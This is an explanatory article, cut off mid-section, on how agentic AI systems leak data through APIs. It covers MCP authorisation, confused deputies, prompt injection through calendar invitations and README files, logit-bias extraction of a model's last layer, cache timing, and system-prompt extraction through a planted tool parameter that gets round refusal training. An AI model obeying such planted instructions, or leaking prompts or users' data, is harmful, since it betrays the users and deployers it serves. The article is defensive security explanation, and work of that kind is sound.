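# API Attack Surface and Abstraction Leakage in Agentic AI Workflows

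## How agents use APIs, and how an API can reveal what it should hide

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another without access to the other program's inner workings. For example, a weather app can send a city's name to a weather service and get back a temperature, and the app's developer doesn't need to know which database or forecasting model the service uses. Most APIs have many endpoints, which are addresses that each offer one operation or a small group of them. A calendar service might have one endpoint for listing events and another for deleting them.

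An AI agent, a fairly new kind of API caller, is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out through a tool, and the model reads the result and chooses again. A tool is an operation with a name, a description and a list of parameters, usually a thin wrapper around one or more API calls. What an agent can do and learn therefore depends on what those APIs accept and return, which is sometimes much more than their designers intended. Abstraction leakage occurs when an interface fails to hide what its designers wanted hidden, so that a caller learns internal facts or reaches internal data and functions.

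### One question through the call loop

Suppose an office worker types "when is my next meeting?" into an assistant that has access to her calendar. The assistant consists mainly of a language model, usually hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and an ordinary program that her employer or a software vendor wrote. The program sends the model her question and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the parameters and their types. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's systems insert these definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions that accompanies the conversation. The model therefore receives tool descriptions as text, alongside its other instructions.

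The model finds a tool for listing calendar events and writes a call to it. The call consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data; here the arguments might set the earliest start time to the present moment and the number of events to one. Writing the call is all that the model does. "The model never runs anything on its own," in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The developer's program extracts the arguments and runs the operation. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code itself, and the model may search several times before the developer's program receives anything.)

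To run the operation, the program sends the calendar service a request with a credential, usually an access token. The token is a string of characters that stands for a permission someone has granted. The service checks the token, looks up the event and returns a record. The program then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's call and the result. The model may answer "at two o'clock" or call another tool, and the program repeats the cycle for as long as the model's replies contain tool calls.

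The returned record can contain far more than a time. Google's published format for Google Calendar events has fields for each attendee's email address, reply and comment, for private properties that other programs have attached, and for the conference call's PIN. Many events leave some of these fields empty, but any that are filled enter the model's context (the text available to the model when it writes) unless the program removes them first. They then stay there, because the program resends the earlier messages with every new request.

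The token takes a different route and normally never enters the context.

| Part of the system | Does it hold the credential? | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | Which tool to call, with which arguments, and what to do with the result |
| The assistant's program | Yes | Whether to run the call, whether to ask the user first, how much of the response to pass to the model |
| The service behind the API | Receives it with each request | Whether the token is valid and covers this operation on this object |

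A token can still get into the context by mistake, such as when a developer pastes one into the system message or a tool returns one. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to treat prompts as "potentially recoverable configuration, not secure storage".

Keeping the token away from the model prevents the model from disclosing it but does little to limit what the model can do with it, because the program attaches the token to whatever call the model writes. The program or the service has to set those limits, and one way is to give the model fewer choices. OpenAI recommends that developers omit any parameter whose value the program already knows. For example, if a customer has already selected an order on the screen, the program can supply the order number to a refund tool, so the model has no opportunity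 to name somebody else's order.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many developers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect their agents to tools that others have written. In this open protocol, a server lists tools and data for agents and runs the calls they make. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that the user sees, such as the office assistant. It creates one client for each server to carry messages between the host and that server. The server offers the tools, and may run on the user's own machine or be a remote service that calls other APIs.

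The client starts by sending a `tools/list` request. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the reply lists a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a parameter for a city name or zip code. The host passes this information to the model. When the model writes a call, the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.

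The Model Context Protocol is designed so that servers learn little about one another. The host keeps the full conversation, each server should receive only the context it needs, and no server should be able to see into another. The protocol's specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them without a separate instruction from the user. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, so an application that runs every call without asking still conforms.

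### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Before answering a request, a service checks who the caller is (authentication) and what that caller may do to a particular object (authorisation). Under the Model Context Protocol's credential rules, a server returns the HTTP status code 401 for an invalid or expired token, and should return 403 for a genuine token that does not permit the operation. If the office worker's token expired overnight, her assistant gets a 401. If the token is valid but allows only reading, and the model writes a call to delete a meeting, the assistant gets a 403.

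A service can authenticate every caller and still fail to check whether a caller may access a particular object. MCP's guidance gives the example of a server that manages shopping baskets. The protocol keeps no session between calls, so the server gives each basket an identifier, which the model repeats in later calls. An attacker who guesses the identifier of another customer's basket can change that basket if the server never checks whose it is. The specification therefore calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability" and tells servers to verify the caller's right to use it on every call.

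A token's scope is the set of operations and data it permits. Google's Calendar API has a scope for seeing, editing, sharing and permanently deleting all the calendars a user can access, and a narrower one for viewing events. *CalendarScopes*, a Google reference for programmers, lists finer divisions, including a scope for free and busy times. The worker's question needs no permission to delete anything. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will do. This applies the rule of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its current task needs. Even a sensible choice can be too broad, since a token for viewing events on all of a user's calendars gives an agent access to years of appointments when it needs only one.

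Under MCP, clients should follow the same rule, but the procedure depends on the server's author. When a server refuses a request, it should name the scopes the request requires, and the client then asks for those. If the first refusal names none, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to be minimal but is written by the server's author. When a later call needs more scopes, the client requests a new token that combines them with the earlier ones. This part of the procedure adds permissions and has no step for giving them up.

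A token also belongs to either a person or a program. With user-delegated access, a person permits a program to act on her behalf, commonly through OAuth, a standard that lets her do so in a browser without giving the program her password. The resulting token identifies her, so the assistant can read the calendars she can read. A service account is an identity that belongs to a program. Model Context Protocol (2025), an older revision, gives the example of an agent that checks a shop's inventory and has no reason to impersonate a particular user. A service account causes problems when a program uses it on behalf of many people. If the office assistant uses one account with access to every employee's calendar, the calendar service receives every request from the same authorised caller, and only the assistant's own program can keep one employee from reading another's appointments.

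A program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is a confused deputy. The office assistant becomes one as soon as a junior employee asks for the chief executive's schedule and gets it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a less obvious version, in which an MCP server acts as an intermediary between many clients and one outside service:

1. The server identifies itself to the outside service with a single fixed ID. A user approves access once, and the service stores a cookie in her browser recording her consent for that ID.
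2. An attacker registers a new client with the server, gives his own web address as the place to send the reply, and gets the user to click a link.
3. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and acts as the user.

The server can prevent this by obtaining consent separately for each client before contacting the outside service. A related rule forbids an MCP server from accepting tokens that were not issued for it or passing them on to the API behind it. A server that forwards tokens unchecked leaves the downstream service with a misleading record of who made the request.

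An MCP server that requires an OAuth token from each user can derive the user's identity from it. Schneider's claim in *Why MCP security is different*, a practitioner's article, that an MCP server cannot identify which user started a request is therefore too broad. It does hold for servers that share one credential among all users or require none, which the protocol permits because authorisation in MCP is optional.

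Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse an agent's authority without obtaining a credential. The attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Suppose a stranger sends the office worker a meeting invitation whose description tells the assistant to email her calendar for the month to an outside address. When she asks about her next meeting, the description arrives with the rest of the event record. If the model follows this instruction and has an email tool, the program sends the message with her token, making the assistant the stranger's confused deputy. Natanzi and Tang call this the indirect form because the attacker never addresses the agent directly and relies on the application to fetch his text.

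*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang et al., 2026) traces the problem to "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to separate directives from data. Conventional software stores a calendar entry in a field and does not execute it. A language model receives the user's question, the tool descriptions and the calendar entry as one sequence of text. Developers can label the text that came from a tool and train models to respect the labels, but the format does not prevent a model from following instructions in that text. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a systematic review of attacks on agents, therefore advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives, and to put the controls outside the model.

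### What an agent adds to the attack surface

A system's attack surface is every point where someone can send it input, get output from it or trigger an action in it. For a calendar service without an agent, these points include its login form, its endpoints and the invitations it accepts from outside. Connecting an agent adds more. Dehghantanha's taxonomy covers the whole agent system, including its memory, its document index and the messages it exchanges with other agents. The additions that involve APIs are tool descriptions, tool results, stored credentials and combinations of tools.

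Whoever writes a tool description can influence the model's choices before any tool has run. In MCP, the server's operator writes the descriptions, and the list of tools may change. Schneider points out that the operator of a remote server can alter a description without any action by the user, whereas a local server changes only when the user installs an update. Descriptions can also leak information. Natanzi and Tang count them among the hidden material that attackers try to make a model repeat, and an outsider who reads an accurate description of an internal tool learns that the tool exists and which parameters it takes.

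Tool results bring in text from web pages, emails, documents and meeting invitations, written by people whom neither the user nor the developer has vetted. Dehghantanha therefore places tool outputs outside the trusted part of the system. His example is a coding assistant that copies a software project and reads its introductory file, where an attacker has inserted an instruction to download and run a program. If the assistant has an unrestricted tool for running commands, a user who only asked it to set up a popular project ends up running the attacker's code.

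An agent accumulates credentials because it needs one for nearly every service it uses. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that attackers may obtain tokens from a client's storage, or from a server that has cached or logged them. An attacker with a stolen token can call the API without the agent. The damage depends on the token's scope. Dehghantanha lists over-broad tokens as the typical precondition for attacks through cloud APIs, whose results include movement into neighbouring systems and unexpected bills.

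Risky combinations of tools are harder to spot in an inventory, because each tool may be harmless alone. An agent with a calendar reader (a source, which retrieves data) and an email sender (a sink, which sends data to someone else) can send appointments outside the company, though neither tool offers that operation. MCP separates servers, so the calendar server has no access to the email server, but the calendar results are in the model's context, and the model can copy them into a call to the email server. The protocol leaves control over such transfers to the host.

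### From Spolsky's law to abstraction leakage

An abstraction is a simplified view of a system that hides the underlying details from its user. Programmers called imperfect abstractions "leaky" long before agents existed. In his November 2002 essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, software developer Joel Spolsky wrote that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". One of his examples was TCP, the protocol that gives internet programs a seemingly reliable connection. TCP runs on top of IP, which may lose packets of data, and conceals the losses by sending the packets again. Resending still causes delays, and it won't help if someone has cut the cable. Spolsky also cited database languages, in which two queries that mean the same thing may differ in speed by a factor of thousands, so a programmer who wants speed has to learn how the database works.

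Spolsky was writing about how difficult programming is. The passage that Willison (2002) quoted that month in his weblog post *Leaky abstractions* concludes that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". Spolsky returned to the theme a month later, recalling a time when a single book by Peter Norton contained everything a programmer needed to know about the IBM PC (Joel on Software, 2002). These complaints don't involve an attacker, only a programmer who would rather not learn the internals but has to in order to get the work done. In a security setting, the caller may want to learn the internals, and the owner of the system wants to keep them private.

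"Abstraction leakage" in this second sense is not a standard security category. Dehghantanha's table of attack vectors doesn't include it, and OWASP and NIST, whose guidance many security teams follow, list the relevant failures under other headings, such as missing authorisation or disclosure of sensitive information. The term is useful because it connects failures that those headings separate. It covers two problems that need different fixes.

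An API can reveal internal facts, such as the name of a database table in an error message, the version of a library, or the existence of an unpublished endpoint. It can also expose internal data or functions, letting a caller read another customer's records or run an operation reserved for staff. The first kind of leak can make the second easier to exploit. For example, if a server numbers its shopping baskets 1041, 1042, 1043, any customer can infer the numbering scheme from her own basket. This does little harm by itself, but if the server also fails to check who owns a basket, she can type 1042 and open a stranger's. MCP's guidance recommends random identifiers, which would hide the scheme and make guessing impractical. The server still needs to check ownership, because an identifier can get out through a log or a shared link.

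MCP's security guidance describes an attack on clients that combines both forms. When a client first connects, the server may refuse the request and give a web address where the client can find out how to obtain a token. A malicious server gives an address inside the client's own network, such as the one from which cloud machines fetch their credentials. The client sends its request from inside the firewall, so an outsider can reach a private service that it could not contact directly. If the client then reports the error back to the server, the wording may disclose how the internal network is laid out.

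### What the screen concealed

Until recently, most people saw an API's response only after a program had turned it into a screen. A calendar app on a phone or in a browser may receive an entire event record but display only the title and time. Returning the full record is convenient for developers because one endpoint can then serve a list of events, a detailed view and a reminder without modification. Anyone who opened the browser's developer tools could read the other fields, but few users did, so an over-broad response could go unnoticed for years if the screens didn't show the extra data.

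An agent usually has no such screen. The program passes the API response to the model in whatever form the developer chose, and the easiest choice is to pass all of it. The conference PIN that the calendar app never displayed is then in the model's context, and may end up in a summary, a message to a colleague or the arguments of the next call. Data over-exposure means passing on data that the user did not ask to share and the task did not require, and it can happen this way without an attacker.

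The screen restricted requests as well. A person using the calendar app can press only the buttons provided, whereas a model can send any argument that the schema allows, including a calendar identifier that no button would have produced. MCP recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its call, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* states that the company's Claude models retry an invalid request two or three times before stopping. In ordinary use, a model that omits a parameter can use the error message to supply it on the second attempt. The same messages describe the API to anyone steering the agent. An attacker could always collect them by hand or with a script, but an agent receives them as part of normal operation, even if developers wrote them for their own colleagues. The MCP specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls.

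Each product's screens show only that product's data, but an agent can combine API responses from several products. For example, a calendar entry may list six attendees and a room, a staff directory gives their job titles, and a travel system shows that two of them have flown in from a competitor's home city. No single response reveals that the companies are discussing a merger, but an agent with all three in its context may infer it while answering a question about who will be in the office on Thursday.

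The developer's program still sits between the API and the model, where the screen used to be. OpenAI's guide leaves the format of a tool's result to the developer, so a few lines of code can reduce the event record to a start time before the model reads it. Someone has to write those lines for each tool, and when a tool comes from somebody else's MCP server, that server's author is the first to choose what it returns.

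## Recovering part of a language model through its public API

Companies that sell access to a language model through an API usually keep its internals secret, including its size and its parameters (the numbers learned in training). In early 2024, two research groups showed that some of these APIs revealed more than their owners intended. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used almost the same method to estimate the internal width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Both groups sent only valid requests to documented endpoints and did linear algebra on the responses.

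### Why scores reveal a model's width

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next one, the model first converts the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. A final matrix, W, turns the hidden state into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. If g is the hidden state and z is the list of scores, then

z = Wg

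W has l rows and h columns, and l is much larger than h. For example, Meta's first LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

Suppose an outsider sends n different prompts and writes the resulting lists of scores side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Every column of Q is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so the rank is at most h, however long the lists are. Each new prompt normally adds an independent column until there are h of them, and then the rank stops rising. The outsider learns h, the model's width, from the value at which it stops.

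Computers round numbers, so a dependent column never comes out as an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular values, which measure how far a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. In exact arithmetic, the number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. With rounding, the values that should be zero are tiny instead, so the group sorted the values and looked for the largest ratio between neighbours. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this gave an estimate of 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, which the group traced to the model's hidden states effectively using only 757 dimensions.

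The same calculation recovers W, with one ambiguity. A singular value decomposition writes Q as UΣVᵀ, and the first h columns of UΣ equal WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix of size h by h. More queries cannot reveal G, because for any invertible G

(WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg

A model with the last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹g would give exactly the same scores for every prompt.

### A model with four tokens

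In this example, the vocabulary has four tokens (l = 4) and the hidden state has two numbers (h = 2). Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The outsider sees only the scores in the middle three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Row of WG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | (1, 1) |
| green | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 | (0, 1) |
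| blue | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 | (1, 2) |
| grey | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 | (2, 1) |

The scores for prompt C are twice those for A plus those for B, so the third prompt adds nothing new. The singular values of the three columns are about 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Two are non-zero, so the width is 2.

The last column of the table shows why W itself remains uncertain. Here G adds the first column of W to the second. The hidden state for prompt A is then (−1, 2) instead of (1, 2), and grey still scores 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The other scores are also unchanged.

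The outsider can also calculate two of the four scores for any new prompt from the other two, because in this model blue always equals red plus green, and grey equals twice red minus green. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this reduces the number of API calls needed for a full list from 25,000 to about 800, once someone has mapped the space.

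### Rebuilding scores that the API did not return

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities, or logprobs, for only the five most likely tokens. It also let callers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 tokens, which developers use to forbid certain words or restrict an answer to a fixed set. Callers could combine these two features to recover the missing scores.

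A token's logprob is its score minus a quantity that is the same for every token in that response. Subtracting one logprob from another cancels this quantity. The procedure was as follows:

1. Send a prompt and note its most likely token, R.
2. Send the prompt again with a large bias, B, on four other tokens. The five tokens in the response are now R and those four.
3. For each biased token i, compute z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B, where y is the returned logprob.
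4. Repeat with the next four tokens.

For example, suppose the bias is 100 and the API returns a logprob of about 0 for the biased token and −93 for R. The difference is 93, and subtracting the bias leaves −7, so the token's true score is 7 below R's. A caller needs scores for slightly more than h tokens to find the width, and for the whole vocabulary to recover W.

The bias option leaks scores even when the API doesn't return logprobs. A caller can repeatedly halve a range of bias values to find the smallest one that makes the model output a given token. The simplest version Carlini and colleagues tried took 10 queries per score and their most efficient took 3.7, compared with 0.25 with logprobs.

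Finlayson and colleagues also had to account for OpenAI's API sometimes returning different probabilities for the same request. They assumed that several copies of the model were running on slightly different hardware. They left the top two tokens unbiased and used the gap between their scores to identify which copy had produced each response, so that they could avoid mixing scores from different copies.

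### What the two groups recovered

Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's permission before attacking five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths they recovered were correct and asked them not to publish two of the widths.

| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
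| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The group did not extract W for the three models with estimates, to protect their weights. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrix had a typical error below 0.0007 per entry after the group corrected for G. By comparison, a randomly initialised matrix was off by about 0.02 in the group's tests on open models. The researchers then deleted the data.

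Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 score lists from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the group guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted responses would have inflated the measured width. Based on that guess, they suggested that the model used about seven billion parameters for each token, but warned that its total could be much higher. This is weaker evidence than the other group's confirmed measurements. OpenAI also doesn't always choose powers of two. For example, babbage-002 has a width of 1,536.

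The attack did not reveal any layer before the last. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers, because those layers are non-linear and the rank argument no longer applies. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that the obstacle is more basic, since many different inner layers produce identical outputs. In Khilar's toy model, 87.5% of the parameters in one inner matrix could change without affecting any score. That figure follows from confining the inputs to 8 of 64 dimensions, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it in a commercial model.

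An attacker could in theory reduce the ambiguity in W. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all hidden states on a sphere and all scores on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Fitting that ellipsoid would leave only a rotation unknown. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The fit's computing time grows with the sixth power of the model's width, so by a rough extrapolation, the fit for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on 64 processors.

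### Theft, or a service to customers

The two groups agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about what providers should do. Carlini and colleagues called the attack model stealing and proposed defences, although they saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning this layer. They were concerned about the precedent, since nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a deployed model of this kind and later work might extract more.

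Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm to providers, and that providers didn't need to change their API practices. A competitor can't use a model's width to rebuild the model or improve its own. Customers can check what they are paying for, because the h-dimensional space of scores is specific to one model. If the scores for a fixed prompt change while the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes as well, the provider has retrained or replaced the last layer. A company whose agent suddenly behaves differently could use this test to find out whether the model has changed.

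Customers have reason to check which model an API is serving. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in hosted models, describes an audit of nine companies that served open Llama models in mid-2024. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. The auditors detected this from text alone, but they needed the published weights as a reference. With a closed model, a customer who has only text can compare the API only with its own past behaviour.

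The case for leaving the APIs unchanged has weakened since 2024. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that their shortcut made it cheaper to reconstruct hidden prompts from scores, but called this a known threat and thought the lower cost unlikely to do harm. A year later, all three co-wrote *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), which used the same geometry to recover hidden prompts two to three and a half times as often as earlier methods. The paper calls next-token probabilities "a considerably more vulnerable attack surface" than researchers had realised. The most practical use of the leak so far has therefore been to read prompts, which belong to the provider's customers.

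### What the providers changed

OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that since 3 March the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March 2024. The change blocks step 2 of the procedure, because biasing a token no longer moves it into the returned list. It also inconvenienced ordinary developers, including the user in the first thread, who had been using the bias to limit the returned list to relevant tokens.

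OpenAI kept the bias option, and one of its help pages still documents the range from −100 to 100. Nazir and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the slower threshold search therefore remained possible on any model that accepted a bias and returned at least one logprob. Later that year, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs, for a handful of models and only through workarounds. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that major models no longer accept the specific queries used in the original attack.

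Providers could keep both features by adding noise to the scores, but if the noise is random each time, an attacker can repeat each prompt and average it away. Boyle and colleagues did this with about 40 repetitions in their tests. They propose computing the noise from the hidden state with a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise and averaging can't remove it. Their version resisted all the attacks they tried and largely preserved output quality, but no major provider is known to use it.

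### Reading an agent's hidden instructions and tools

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model loses little if an outsider recovers W. The matrix belongs to the provider, and nobody can run a model with the last layer alone. The company is exposed mostly through its system message, which contains its instructions and tool definitions.

Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from the log probabilities (logprobs) that the target model assigns as it writes its reply. It recovered 60% of hidden coding prompts word for word from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, and 22% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. On a 0-to-100 scale of overlap between recovered and true tokens, the method scored 93 on coding prompts but only 38 and 34 on two collections of system messages. It also needed logprobs for thousands of tokens and worked poorly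 on models it had not trained against. Few agents give their users logprobs, so most attackers have to work with text.

Attackers can often recover function schemas and system prompts from a model's text output alone. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), Pelrine and colleagues reported that assistants built on GPT-4 readily disclosed their function schemas. Zhou and colleagues cite later work in which plain requests reliably extracted system prompts, including from commercial products. *Just Ask* (2026) automates this with a coding agent that questions other models and refines its approach as it goes. In one comparison, the recovered prompt matched the meaning, though not the exact wording, of a prompt that others had obtained by decompiling the product's software. Most closed products have no original available for comparison, so the attacker can only check whether repeated extractions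 agree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model may generate the same plausible but false instruction twice.

Developers have trained newer models to refuse requests such as "repeat your system prompt". *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) describes a way around this training that uses the tool interface:

1. The attacker gets a coding agent to connect to a tool he controls.
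2. The tool's schema includes a text parameter, which its description defines as the system prompt.
3. When the model calls the tool, it fills in the parameter as it would any other, and the agent's program sends the text to the attacker.

The conversation contains no request for a secret, so the model is less likely to refuse. The attack requires the attacker to have their own tool on the agent's list, which an ordinary user of a web assistant doesn't have. Developers make this possible when they install other people's MCP servers.

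Agents' prompts are harder to recover in full than chatbots' prompts. According to *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), earlier attacks treated a system prompt as a simple piece of text, but an agent's prompt may contain program-like logic and tool schemas. These attacks became less successful as prompts grew longer and more structured, and when the service showed callers only part of the model's output. But an attacker may need only one tool name and its parameters to write a more precise prompt injection.

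A caller can also find out which model an agent uses. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a program that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when it doesn't know the system prompt. An attacker can then choose attacks known to work on that version.

Of the leaks in this section, the exposure of instructions and tools matters most to someone deploying an agent, because it takes little effort and reveals the deployer's own design. Telling the model to keep its prompt secret offers little protection, since that instruction is part of the text the attacker is trying to manipulate. It also doesn't help if a company stores its system prompts in a database that outsiders can reach. It is safer to write the system message assuming that strangers will read it, and to leave access control to the services behind the tools.

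### Timing a shared cache

An attacker can also discover a prompt by timing the API's responses. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. Many requests begin with the same text, so providers use prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results for that text and reuses them so that the first token arrives sooner. If customers share a cache, one customer can send a guess at the beginning of another's prompt and time the response. A fast reply suggests that someone has recently sent the same text. As *CacheProbe* (2026) explains, an attacker can reconstruct a cached prompt token by token by extending a correct guess.

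In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used statistical tests on response times to detect prompt caching. They tested 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared the cache across users. The response times also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, is a decoder-only Transformer, the same general design as a chatbot's. OpenAI had not published this.

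The audit showed that companies had shared caches, but not that anyone had read a customer's prompts through them. Other researchers have reconstructed users' prompts, but on open-source serving software that they could run themselves. The audit's measurements are also two years old, and a provider can separate its caches at any time.

Agents are well suited to caching, because their programs resend the whole conversation on every cycle and every user's conversation starts with the same system message and tool list. A timing attack would also reach this shared beginning first. The deployer can't fix this, since only the company running the model controls the cache. But the deployer can ask whether the provider separates caches by customer, and ask again if its requests pass through a gateway, a service that relays traffic to several model providers. If the gateway sends everyone's requests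 under a single account, all its customers will share a cache even when the provider separates caches by account.

Separate caches cost money because customers can no longer reuse one another's results. Zhou and colleagues describe SafeKV, a compromise that shares only the parts of a prompt that a detector classifies as harmless. In its developers' tests, SafeKV blocked over 94% of timing attacks and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as fully separate caches. The protection depends on the detector, which would have to flag an ordinary-looking list of tools as confidential.

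An eavesdropper on the network can also learn about a model's replies, even when the traffic is encrypted. APIs that stream a reply token by token tend to send each token in its own packet, so the packet sizes reveal the tokens' lengths. Zhou and colleagues report an experiment in which a model trained on token lengths reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' replies and identified the topic of 55%.

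### Copying what a model does

A competitor can also copy a model's behavior through its API without recovering any parameters, by sending it a large number of prompts and training another model to imitate the answers. This practice, called distillation, requires no logprobs or bias option, so the 2024 changes do not prevent it. Boyle and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that someone may have used OpenAI's outputs to build a competing product.

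How much capability a copy acquires is less clear. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which imitations learned mostly the style of the original and rarely its factual knowledge or abilities, and they conclude that this reduces the threat to the most advanced models. But the experiments tested only particular imitations, and a company with more money, better-chosen prompts and a stronger model of its own might get further. Even a partial copy is more useful to a competitor than W, because it can answer questions. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack was more dangerous than distillation.

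Distillation is mainly the model provider's problem. For a company deploying an agent, the asset most worth copying may be the information behind its tools, such as a technical library that took years to assemble. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) studies attacks that copy this information, using a system called ToolSiphon. The attacker picks a tool and asks the agent questions that should make the model use it. The model turns each question into search terms and bases its answer on the retrieved text. The attacker collects these answers to reconstruct the source without direct access to it.

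Leaked tool descriptions help ToolSiphon target a tool, because it compares them to write questions that will trigger that tool and not similar ones. If it has no descriptions of the other tools, it generates substitutes, so keeping the tool list private does not rule out the attack. Each question may also be one the agent was built to answer, so a permission check on single documents won't catch a caller who is allowed to read any document but not to copy the whole collection. To detect this, the deployer has to track how much of the source each caller has retrieved over time.

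## An exposed API description and a revealing error message: McKinsey's Lilli platform

An outsider who can read the database where an AI assistant's hidden instructions are stored doesn't need to extract them from the model. On 28 February 2026, an autonomous agent belonging to CodeWall, a security start-up, broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. According to CodeWall, the agent started without a password and within two hours could read and change Lilli's entire production database, including the system prompts. McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and said it fixed it within hours, but it has not confirmed CodeWall's figures.

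Consultants use Lilli to chat with a language model, analyse documents and search the firm's research. A team built the first version in about five weeks in 2023, according to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*, and all employees had access by that October. By early 2026, over 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees were using it. Lilli uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software splits documents into short passages called chunks, finds the chunks most relevant to a question and places them in the model's context.

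### From the documentation to the database

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the intrusion roughly as follows:

1. The agent mapped the systems that McKinsey exposed to the internet and found Lilli's API documentation, which described over 200 endpoints.
2. Most of the endpoints required authentication, but 22 did not.
3. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to the database. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names from its own requests.
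4. Over fifteen attempts, it used the error messages to work out the structure of the database query, until production data came back.
5. It combined this flaw with a missing ownership check to read individual employees' search histories.

The missing check is the same failure as in the shopping-basket example. The documentation made the search faster, but hiding it would still have left the 22 endpoints open.

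It is unclear why so many endpoints had no authentication. An anonymous commenter claiming inside knowledge wrote in the Hacker News thread *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform* that, a year or more earlier, employees could reach Lilli only through the company's private network and single sign-on. If so, some endpoints may have relied on the network for protection and lost that protection when Lilli became reachable from outside. McKinsey has not explained the change.

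### Why protecting the values did not protect the field names

SQL is the language most programs use to query their databases. In an SQL injection, a program builds a query by pasting in text from a user, and the database executes part of that text as a command. The standard defence is a parameterised query, which has placeholders for the user's values.

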